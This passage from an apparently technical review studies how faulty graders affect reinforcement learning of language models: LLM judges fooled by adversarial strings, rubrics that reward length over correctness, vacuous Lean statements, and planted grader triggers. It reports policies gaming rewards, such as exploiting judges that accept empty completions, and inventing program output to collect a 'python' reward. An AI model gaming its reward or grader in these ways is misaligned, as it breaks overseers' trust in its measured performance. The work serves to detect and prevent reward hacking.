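| 10, covering all nine classes | 4.0% | 100% |
| 50, mostly from two classes | 99.9% | 100% |
| The 10 that had worked most often | 98.2% | 100% |
| All 265, in their original proportions | 32.3% | 100% |
| All 265, with equal weight for each class | 10.0% | 100% |

Fine-tuning on the ten most successful strings made the judge far easier to fool. The version with the lowest false-acceptance rate rejected about one right answer in six. A developer who tested the judge only on the strings used for fine-tuning would have missed both problems, because every version rejected almost all of those strings. Most of these results come from a single fine-tuning run each, so their exact order may not be reliable.

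A search using two other models produced 3,954 new strings. The false-acceptance rate on them was 12.3% for the version with equally weighted classes and 31% for the version with the original proportions. A search of the fine-tuned judges' own output found no strings that caused false acceptances among 50 candidates for Omni-Judge and 807 for Qwen3-30B. The search with other models is probably more relevant to training, because the policy is usually a different model from the judge.

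Using the fine-tuned Qwen3-30B as the judge during policy training prevented all the collapses. On MATH, the average number of false acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42, and the policy's accuracy was 19.0% instead of 15.4%. The policy had found by itself that the original judge accepted empty completions, and the fine-tuned judge rejected nearly all of them. Two of the ten runs still drifted towards very short completions. The comparison used one judge and a policy with half a billion parameters, so a stronger policy might find the remaining failures.

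### Separating judge error from rubric error

In the medical study mentioned earlier, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with rubric rewards. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models regraded the completions with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Any difference between the judge's score and the panel's therefore came from their verdicts rather than the rubric.

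Every 25 steps, the team calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong new credits, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong new credits, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Final score on HealthBench (0.214 before training) | 0.277, after a peak of 0.293 | 0.316 |

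HealthBench is a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its scores confirm that the medical policy trained with the weak judge got worse after step 200, although its training reward kept rising.

Some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes, because on medical answers labelled by experts, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes such mistakes less likely.

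The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. A judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole, gave credit for something the completion only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A tester could use these groups to design near-misses, for example by deleting half of a two-part recommendation.

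The team then tested the rubric by having the three panel models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the same model before training. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the trained policy's answers about one point higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 2.9 lower for conciseness and 1.0 lower overall.

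The rubrics' weighting probably explains the conflict between the two kinds of judgement. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% concerned the absence of errors or other faults. During training, answers grew to nearly three times their original length and contained more false claims. The conflict was much smaller on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults.

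The instructions for judging without a rubric may have exaggerated the preference for the untrained model, because they required the panel to score conciseness and to mark down long answers that contained several errors. No physicians compared the answers, and the team ran each training configuration only once.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline using criteria from physicians. The trained policy covered more of the rubric, but its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. In one reply to an emergency, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters. The study attributes the decline to adding up points across criteria, which lets a policy make up for missing the crucial decision by including minor advice. Grouping the same criteria and requiring all those in a group to be met recovered a third of the loss, while shortening the answers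 recovered almost none. Scale AI addresses the same problem by recommending no reward unless the most important facts are correct.

### What probes can show about a rubric

Probes labelled by the rubric's stated criteria can show that a criterion is too vague for judges to agree on, but they can't show that an important criterion is missing. To find missing criteria, a tester needs people to rank whole answers without seeing the rubric. If the judge's verdicts on the individual criteria are right but its total scores rank the answers differently than people do, the criteria or their weights are wrong.

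This reasoning assumes that the judge follows the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this assumption by reversing the meaning of a criterion without changing the answer. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it kept the original verdict in 83.2% of cases for answers from one model and 67.8% for answers from another. Scores from such a judge reveal little about the rubric, because they often stay the same when the rubric changes.

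*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics on tasks that supply a few documents and ask for a conclusion the documents cannot support. A language model writes a rubric, and an attacker model writes an answer designed to score well on it. The rubric fails if this answer scores at least as high as an honest one and makes a claim ruled out for that task. A separate model, the oracle, decides whether the answer makes such a claim.

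One task asked for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, using documents that reported no prevention trials. One criterion in the generated rubric gave full marks for an answer of 0.0%, although a lack of trials does not show that a drug has no effect. The judge applied the rubric as written and gave the attacker's answer 100 out of 100, but gave only 36 to the honest answer, which explained that the documents did not provide this probability.

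In tests by Qin and colleagues, rubrics from eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. On 45 harder tasks, rubrics based on the researchers' own lists of forbidden claims never failed, partly because the oracle uses the same lists. The failure rate also depends heavily on the oracle. Three oracle configurations gave failure rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% for the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores.

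## Formal proofs: a sound checker and a wrong statement

A rubric judge can misapply a sound criterion, but formal proof almost eliminates this kind of error. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The policy earns a reward only if its proof passes. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that presented RLVR as effectively free of reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

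The kernel is close to perfect, but the September release notes of Lean (2026) describe three faults, since fixed, that made it possible to prove a false statement. These faults matter only for deliberately constructed proofs from an untrusted source, but a policy in training is such a source. The software around the kernel can also fail. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, report that a bug in older versions let at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 count as successes although the kernel had never checked them.

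Updates can fix such bugs but not a wrong statement, because Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't check that the statement matches what its author meant. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into formal statements and then proves them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Most of those errors probably came from the translation.

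### Trivial steps and trivial statements

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, shows which parts of a formal proof people need to read. It consists of 175,187 machine-written Lean files. A critic, Nielsen, noticed that the files define one geometric condition as always true and concluded that they prove nothing.

Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled the files, which took 52 hours, and confirmed that the proof uses a trivially true condition. But the final theorem has no assumptions, relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and states the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A trivial condition inside such a proof does not invalidate it, because the kernel checks that the conclusion follows, whatever the intermediate steps mean.

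If the same condition had replaced the theorem's conclusion, the proof would have been worthless. Readers therefore need to understand the statement and the definitions it uses. These take only a few lines for the Riemann hypothesis, but a benchmark can contain thousands of statements, many of them translated by language models, and each one needs the same attention.

### One statement too lenient, one too strict

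Most formal theorems have the form "if these assumptions hold, then this conclusion holds". Suppose a theorem assumes that a whole number *x* is both less than 0 and greater than 0, and concludes that *x* = 7. No number meets both assumptions, so the theorem is true whatever it concludes, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous. A policy can earn the reward by showing that the assumptions contradict each other, without working on the conclusion.

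Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a less obvious case in an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an endless repeating sequence of letters, where *N* is the shortest distance after which the sequence repeats. The translation expressed "shortest" by assuming that the sequence does not repeat after any smaller number of letters. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and every sequence repeats after 0 letters, so the assumption was false for every sequence, which made the theorem vacuous.

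A missing condition can have the opposite effect. In another CombiBench problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first formal version did not require the points to be different. If all 997 points are in the same place, there is only one red point, so the formal statement is false. No policy could prove it, even one that could solve the original problem.

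The corrected version requires the points to be distinct. It also stops counting each point as the midpoint between itself and itself, which had produced extra red points. Adding only the distinctness condition would have changed the statement from too strict to too lenient.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions usually make a statement easier to prove. This is true when a translation drops part of the conclusion. For example, one olympiad problem requires proving an inequality and finding when equality holds, but its translation requires only the inequality. Dropping an assumption makes a statement harder to prove, because it must then hold in more cases.

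During training, a false statement only wastes computing time, because no completion can earn a reward, but a vacuous statement rewards the policy for finding contradictions in badly written assumptions.

### The audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They divide the faults into three classes:

- **Fidelity:** the formal statement differs from the intended problem.
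- **Evaluation loopholes:** the grading software accepts something that is not a proper proof.
- **Maintenance:** the original problem is wrong, or changes to Lean and its library have broken the statement or altered its meaning.

Some of their 12 automatic checks try to prove that a statement is broken, by searching small values for a counterexample or by deriving a contradiction from the assumptions. Another looks for new axioms, which are claims that Lean accepts without proof and that a policy could simply cite.

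Other checks concern arithmetic. Lean gives every operation a result, even where ordinary mathematics does not. Dividing by zero gives 0, and in the natural numbers, so does 2 − 3. One problem uses the formula *t*² − 12*t* + 180, which equals 160 when *t* = 2. In Lean's natural numbers, 4 − 24 is 0, so the formula gives 180 and the intended answer is wrong. When a check finds such an operation, it tries to prove that it is safe, for example that a divisor is never zero, and gives a warning if it cannot.

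The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof of the fault. Half of those 398 were axioms in ProverBench, and 79 of the findings were counterexamples. Neither total is an error rate, because one statement can trigger several checks and the audit counted copies separately, including those in seven versions of miniF2F.

Many of the other findings may be harmless, because a check can miss a condition that makes the operation safe. The team used GPT-5.2 to filter 427 warnings from ProverBench down to 277, and reports that every known fault was kept. But in their test on 55 labelled warnings from the same benchmark, GPT-5.2 dismissed 7 of the 42 real faults.

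The team corrected 20 unprovable statements to see how faults affect scores. Two proving models had solved none of the originals, since no proof was possible. After the corrections, one model solved three and the other solved two. Weak statements raise scores instead, so pass rates fell when the team tested models on a corrected version of ProofNet. A benchmark with both faults can therefore have a plausible average score even though many of its items are wrong.

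### Proving the opposite as a probe

Lean can also check a proof that a statement is faulty. Proving the negation, usually by giving a counterexample, shows that the statement is false, and deriving a contradiction from its assumptions shows that it is vacuous. Either proof is conclusive, whoever or whatever found it. Failing to find such a proof is weak evidence that the statement is sound, because the search may have missed one.

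Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, apply a related probe to finished proofs. They replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and run the proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. They added this probe after language models had missed contradictory assumptions in a formal statement. One model had translated the statement back into English, and another had judged it faithful. A training team could run the same probe on every proof that earns a reward.

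For problems with a definite answer, a tester can put wrong answers into the statement and try to prove each resulting version. This is the near-miss test applied to a statement instead of a completion. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tried the right answer and seven wrong ones in each statement. Across these and related runs, the method flagged 225 statements. Two judges agreed that 187 (83%) were unfaithful and 17 were faithful.

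Agents can also find faults in a task while attempting it. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building verified software, lets agents submit a proof that no program can meet a specification, so that an impossible task does not count as their failure. An unexpectedly easy proof is another warning sign. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody had noticed that a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had been mistranslated into a weaker form until the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of it.

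Repeated failure to prove a goal can also be a sign that the goal is false. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, three false goals passed several rounds of AI review. The agent kept restructuring its proofs until a person constructed counterexamples.

### Faults that need someone who knows the theorem

A statement can be true, provable and free of contradictions but still be the wrong theorem. Lean cannot detect this, because the intended theorem exists only in a textbook or somebody's mind.

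| Fault | Usual effect | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory assumptions | Too lenient | Prove the contradiction |
| Missing condition that makes the theorem false | Too strict | Prove the negation |
| New axiom | Too lenient | List the axioms |
| Unusual arithmetic | Either | A program flags it and a reader decides |
| Missing part of the conclusion | Too lenient | Compare with the intended theorem |
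| Wrong concept or wrong range of values | Either | Compare with the intended theorem |

Faults that can be found only by comparing the formal statement with the textbook theorem may be far more common. The automatic checks proved only five faults among the 371 problems in the original version of ProofNet. Another audit of ProofNet, whose labels Mei and Douglas used, judged 204 of 367 statements unfaithful. Some of those 204 are stronger than the textbook theorem, so a proof of one would still prove the original, but the gap between five and 204 is too large for this to explain all of it.

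Language models can make the comparison, though not reliably. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested several on 92 problems. The most accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.5, detected 87% of the faults, but only 30% of the faults it reported were real. Mei and Douglas combined newer models with the placeholder probe and numerical tests of formulas. On a set of statements about special functions, 4.8% of the statements their method accepted were wrong, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.5 alone. But the method also flagged 45% of the correct statements, while GPT-5.5 flagged 18%.

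Writing a second formal version and proving it equivalent to the first helps only if the second is right. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two cases where the proof of equivalence succeeded because no program could satisfy either version. Even a perfect translation is unprovable if the textbook's theorem is false. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) lists such theorems, including a claim about covering spaces that needs an extra condition.

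### SpecGuard: proving that a coding task is broken

Ordinary coding tasks can be impossible too, if the tests contradict the description. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, use Lean to prove such conflicts before any agent attempts the task. Their system has three steps:

1. A language model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean program that behaves as the description requires.
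2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean.
3. A third connects the two, and Lean checks whether the program fails any of the tests.

One task requires Django to write years with four digits, so the year 1 should appear as 0001. A deliberately corrupted test expected 001. The Lean program produced 0001, which gave a certificate that no implementation with the same behaviour could pass that test.

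The certificate covers only the two translations, and Lean cannot check whether either is faithful. The program also gives just one output for each input. If the description allows several, the certificate may show a conflict that does not exist.

Biyani and Dvijotham tested the system on 349 SWE-bench tasks with corrupted tests and compared it with a language-model judge that took the majority of five verdicts.

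| | SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | Judge, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict detected | 57.0% | 72.8% | 60.2% |
| Conflict certified in Lean | 51.1% | 49.6% | – |
| Wrongly found no conflict | 8.1% | 6.6% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Conflict reported on the original task | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.3% |

With the same model, the judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard. SpecGuard missed fewer only because it returned "inconclusive" for a third of the tasks. SpecGuard's advantage is that other people can recheck its certificates. The last row counts conflicts reported in the original tasks as false alarms, but some may be real, since OpenAI's audits found mismatches between prompts and tests in those tasks.

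An expert examined 60 of the certificates and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. One proof never used the test's requirement, so it would have certified a conflict with any test. The verdict was still correct because the task contained a conflict.

Another 51 of the corrupted tests checked behaviour the description did not mention. Biyani and Dvijotham consider "inconclusive" the right result for these, but GPT-5.6 Sol certified a conflict in 32% of its runs on them. The model may have inferred the intended behaviour from the existing code.

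On 22 real conflicts from GitHub projects, SpecGuard certified eight, detected one more by running the Lean program, was inconclusive on 12, and wrongly found no conflict in the last. A "no conflict" result does not prove that a task is solvable. SpecGuard can find tests that require the wrong behavior, but it cannot find weak tests, because tests that accept almost anything do not contradict the description.

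## Training on faulty graders: planted errors and a leaky test suite

An audit measures how often a grader errs on a set of probes, but a team deciding which errors to fix also needs to know which ones will harm the policy. The judge experiments showed that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. Several teams have therefore trained policies on graders with known faults, which they planted themselves or found with a larger test suite.

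### Random errors and the index J

The simplest case is a grader that errs at random. It accepts every wrong completion with the same probability *a* and rejects every right one with the same probability *b*, whatever the completion contains. Let *T* be the true reward, 1 for a right completion and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong completion earns *a* on average and a right one earns 1 − *b*, so one formula covers both:

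expected reward = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*T* = *a* + *J* × *T*

*J*, which statisticians call Youden's index, is one minus the sum of the two error rates. If a policy solves a share *s* of its attempts, its average reward is *a* + *J* × *s*, where *a* is the false acceptance rate. With both error rates at 10%, *J* is 0.8, and a policy that solves 5% of its attempts has an average reward of 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, which is the 14% apparent success rate in the first worked example.

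GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant *a* and leaves a signal proportional to *J*. It then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors also change. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that for large groups

average advantage of right completions − average advantage of wrong ones = *J* ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

The 10% error rates reduce this gap from 2.0 to 1.6 for a policy that succeeds on half its attempts, and from about 4.6 to 2.3 for one that succeeds on 5%. The same grader therefore weakens the signal by a fifth on medium tasks and by half on hard ones.

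The sign of *J* determines the direction of learning:

- **Positive:** right completions earn more on average, so wrong ones become rarer. With enough training they disappear.
- **Zero:** right and wrong completions earn the same on average, so training has no direction.
- **Negative:** wrong completions earn more, and training eliminates the right ones.

Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", because errors slow learning without changing where it ends. This assumes the policy sometimes solves the task, since training cannot reinforce a solution that never appears. It also assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many training set-ups include such a penalty, and in Rad and colleagues' analysis the policy then settles at an accuracy that depends on *J*.

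To test the theory, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changed the verdicts of a test suite. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. Each result is an average over five runs.

| *J* | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
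| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning moved in the predicted direction in every row. These runs did not test the claim about the final outcome, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still well behind. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested that claim with two smaller models on school arithmetic. Generating more completions per question brought sharply diminishing returns and did not close the gap.

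The two studies also differ on which error does more harm. At a *J* of 0.3, false acceptances did more harm in Rad and colleagues' study, while false rejections did more in the arithmetic study. The formula for the advantage gap may explain the difference. For the same *J*, false acceptances weaken the signal more when the policy usually fails, and false rejections weaken it more when the policy usually succeeds. The Python model usually failed, so both results would fit the formula if the arithmetic models solved most of their problems.

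### Errors that come back

Random errors partly cancel out over many completions. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured how much random error an 8-billion-parameter model could tolerate on short Python problems. In their main runs, they inverted the test results for whole groups of completions, choosing new groups each time. Average scores stayed within one point of clean training when they inverted up to 20% of groups, and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. Given the uncertainty in the results, the loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

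The results also depended on how the errors clustered. Inverting every completion in 10% of groups lowered the best score by about one point. Inverting 10% of completions individually lowered it by almost four, though only two runs support that figure. Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so at 10% the average signal is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the clean one. Inverting individual completions also changes the comparison within the group.

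Plesner and colleagues note that their experiments do not represent a grader's persistent blind spots. Real graders repeat the same mistake, often on several completions for one question. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures within groups of eight completions, although some of the correlation may arise because some questions are harder to grade than others. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that adding more checkers would not remove this kind of correlation, because it is a property of the training group.

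A wrong answer key is the extreme case, because it produces the same wrong verdicts every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on keys that contained wrong answers the model had produced. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. With every key wrong, training worked no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box.

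An earlier study had found much less harm from the same set of answers labelled wrong. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those answers were right. They had been falsely rejected because the reference answers listed only one of several valid solutions or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form.

They found similar harm from mistakes people made. In a sample of 600 database questions, 372 had faulty annotations, and training on the uncorrected sample gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one. Algorithms designed to compensate for random errors did not help with the wrong maths keys. Those algorithms assume that an error is equally likely on any question, whereas a wrong key affects the same question every time.

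### Planted errors in an exact grader

A policy can learn to cause grading errors that depend on what it writes, but not random ones. Egashira and colleagues studied such output-dependent errors using sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can grade these perfectly. They planted one fault at a time in the grader and used the fault-free version to track the policy's true success rate.

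The table gives the share of new problems that two models solved on the first attempt. Each model trained for 500 steps, with 256 completions per step.

| Planted fault | Qwen3, 1.7B | OLMo 3, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula markup | 85.2% | 93.0% |
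| Rejects right answers that lack that markup | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| *Model before training* | *20.6%* | *16.2%* |

Strict errors mostly delayed learning. The policy first stopped using the rejected format, then improved almost as it would have with an exact grader. Learning continued even when the grader rejected every answer in English. Almost every right answer failed at first, but Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to write answers whose language the software misidentified. Other strict errors are harder to avoid. If a grader rejects all answers in one subject, the policy has no accepted answers to learn from there. TinyV's gains on hard maths questions also came from restoring missing rewards.

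Among the lenient errors, "Certainly" and the 10% tolerance let true success rise for a while before it plateaued, while "python" made it collapse. In each case the policy learned to earn the reward on nearly every attempt, so the rewards within a group became equal and the learning signal disappeared.

*J* would not have predicted the collapse. Suppose 1% of wrong completions contain a trigger, and the grader accepts only those wrong completions. The false-acceptance rate is 1%, and with no false rejections *J* is 0.99, close to perfect. But the formula assumes that every wrong completion has the same chance of acceptance. Wrong completions with the trigger get the same reward as right ones, so the policy can learn to write more of them. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when the initial false-acceptance rate was very low.

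A lower false-acceptance rate can even accompany a worse result. When they made the numerical tolerance one-sided, the grader accepted near answers only above the right value or only below it. This shrank the set of wrong answers it accepted, but both models ended up worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided rule probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

A tight tolerance was not always safe either. A third model, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, lost accuracy during training at every tolerance except the tightest, one part in 10,000. At that tolerance, which the cascade in the maths audit also used, the model stopped improving early.

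Repeating the main experiments with three random seeds gave the same pattern, as did a 32-billion-parameter model trained for 250 steps.

### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

Rewarding "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because of the text that accompanied each word. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" added it to the start of an ordinary solution, which was often right. The word "python" was harmless in itself, but a policy rewarded for it learned a whole way of answering, in which it wrote something resembling a program and invented the output.

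Egashira and colleagues measure this with the trigger's conditional advantage. They grade a sample of completions with the exact grader, calculate each completion's advantage within its group, and average the advantages of those that contain the trigger:

conditional advantage of trigger *t* = sum of true advantages of completions containing *t* ÷ number of completions containing *t*

In the earlier group of 16 completions, the 4 right ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the 12 wrong ones −0.58. A trigger that appears in two right and two wrong completions has a conditional advantage of +0.58, so the completions containing it are, on average, better than the group as a whole. A trigger that appears only in four wrong completions has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

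They then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of completions. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
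| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding a common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" repeated the prompt and never gave an answer. Rewarding common phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, because the policy kept doing much of the right work. Rarer phrases with a positive conditional advantage could also cause a plateau, since they spread along with the correct solutions that contained them.

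Rarer phrases with a negative value mostly disappeared. Early in training, learning to solve the problems reduced the use of "let me verify" before the false rewards could make it common. The starting model therefore affects which faults matter. The instruction-following model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other two had no effect on it.

These results give a rough way to rank the lenient errors an audit finds. A tester can sample completions from the starting policy and count how many would trigger each error. Calculating the conditional advantage is harder because it requires correct verdicts on the sample. The ranking may not apply outside this setting, because the phrase experiments used one model, one kind of arithmetic and one run per phrase, and every phrase appeared in at least one completion in twenty.

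### A trigger that pays half the time

Egashira and colleagues also made the grader reward the trigger only sometimes. When wrong answers containing "python" earned a reward 80% of the time, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger, and its progress was close to what an exact grader produced.

The GRPO formula suggests why. A policy might write the trigger in nearly every completion and almost never solve the problem. If the grader always rewards the trigger, every completion gets a reward of 1 and all the advantages are zero. A rare correct solution then gets no advantage, so the policy can't recover. If the grader rewards the trigger half the time, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both about 0.5. A correct solution then gets an advantage of about +1, while a wrong one with the trigger averages slightly below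 zero, so training still favours solving the problem.

One of the 80% runs fits this account. Qwen's success rate fell, as in a collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps.

Gupta and Joshi explain the result differently, saying that the trigger rewarded only half the time had too low a conditional advantage. But Egashira and colleagues define conditional advantage with the exact grader's rewards, so changing how often the faulty grader rewards the trigger does not change the initial conditional advantage. The reliability of the reward is better treated as a third factor, alongside conditional advantage and initial frequency.

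### MBPP and its larger test suite

Planted faults make the mechanism visible, but engineers do not usually build graders that accept anything containing a particular word. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested the faults in the test suite of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises that people use for training. Each exercise has an average of 3.1 tests. The EvalPlus project generated about 105 tests per exercise and published them as MBPP+. EvalPlus had done the same for HumanEval, where, according to Gupta and Joshi, an 80-fold increase in tests lowered measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%.

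The experiment trained two sets of policies using the same 250 tasks, random seeds and amount of compute. One set earned rewards for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the extra tests in MBPP+. The main model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, was trained with five seeds for 400 steps per run. The author preregistered the measures and thresholds for the main comparisons.

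After training, both sets of policies attempted 292 new tasks, graded with the extra tests. Policies trained on the larger suite solved 0.20 percentage points more of them. Given the uncertainty, the true difference could be as large as 0.75 points, half the preregistered limit of 1.5.

That bound is less reassuring given how little the policies learned. Training raised their scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and by about 1.7 on HumanEval. A loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the average gain. The experiment rules out a large absolute loss but cannot show that the weak suite did no harm.

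Policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than the others but were no better on new tasks, so anyone comparing only the training curves would have overestimated their ability.

### Predicting where the false rewards go

Before training, a cheap audit sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model. For each task it calculated

leakiness = programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones ÷ programs that pass the original tests

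This predicted well which tasks would later reward disputed programs, those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The rank correlation was 0.80, or 0.79 after allowing for task difficulty. On tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the others.

The author repeated the design with two other small models, using a plan fixed before collecting their data.

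| | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the audit and later disputed rewards | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of disputed rewards on flagged tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Disputed programs that were truly wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

The last row comes from examining every disputed program under written rules that a person had approved. For Qwen, 1,342 of the 2,821 disputed programs had real bugs. The others were disputed for reasons such as an extra test that rejected correct code, used an input the task did not allow, or ran out of time. Careful review lowered the estimated share with real bugs from 68.8% under the first version of the rules to 59.9% and then 47.6% under later versions. The Llama figure had the least review, so it may be too high.

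About 15% of the Qwen policies' rewards went to disputed programs, so only about 7% went to programs with confirmed bugs.

The audit can also help decide which test suites to repair first. Fixing the 18 worst would remove about half of the disputed rewards, although in some of those tasks the extra tests are at fault. But sixteen samples were too few to establish that a task was clean. During training, policies earned disputed rewards on 74 tasks that the audit had marked as clean.

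Being able to predict where false rewards will go does not necessarily mean being able to predict harm. On 47 new tasks with leaky original tests, Qwen policies trained on the weak suite scored 1.6 points lower than the others. They may have learned bad habits for such tasks, but the author made that comparison after seeing the data, and five tasks produced 60% of the difference. DeepSeek-Coder policies trained on the weak suite scored higher than the others.

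### Why the false rewards did not grow

About 15% of Qwen's rewards went to disputed programs throughout training, while DeepSeek-Coder's share fell slightly. The untrained models already made the same characteristic errors. In 9 of 11 persistent cases, the error appeared at least as often in the untrained models' programs that passed the weak tests as in the trained policies' passing programs. In this experiment, the weak suite therefore rewarded mistakes the models already made, and there was no sign that the policies were learning new ways to exploit it.

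A preregistered follow-up ran the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and again found no growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, but the Llama runs would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

These runs were also short. The study's counts imply that each 400-step run produced about 6,400 programs, so each of the 250 tasks came up only about three times, with eight programs sampled each time. A wrong program that the grader accepts for one task had little opportunity to spread. Doubling the number of steps raises the count to about six times per task. All three models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and the tasks were short exercises, so the result is weak evidence about a large policy trained for thousands of steps on long coding tasks.

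### Why the two experiments are compatible

Lenient errors caused severe damage in the arithmetic experiment but almost none in the coding experiment. *J* cannot explain the difference, because both graders started with a positive *J*. Gupta and Joshi attribute it to whether the policy can exploit the error. The word triggers were exploitable, but the coding policies apparently could not turn the MBPP leaks into a strategy.

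One reason is that the planted trigger worked on every question, so each of the 128,000 completions in a run could reinforce the same habit. A bug that passes three tests for one MBPP task usually earns no reward on another. A general habit, such as ignoring unusual inputs, would earn the policy a reward on some tasks and lose it the reward on others, somewhat like the trigger that was rewarded only part of the time.

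The wrong programs also resembled correct ones. Passing even three tests normally requires most of a solution, so learning to write these programs overlaps with learning to solve the task. The wrong programs were varied, and in the largest persistent case, no two of the 55 confirmed ones were the same.

This explanation would not hold if the policy found a shortcut that works across many tasks, as happened in the training runs that collapsed with language-model judges. A weak test suite could then do as much damage as a planted trigger, even with no change in the false-acceptance rate measured before training.

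### A theory of exploitable errors

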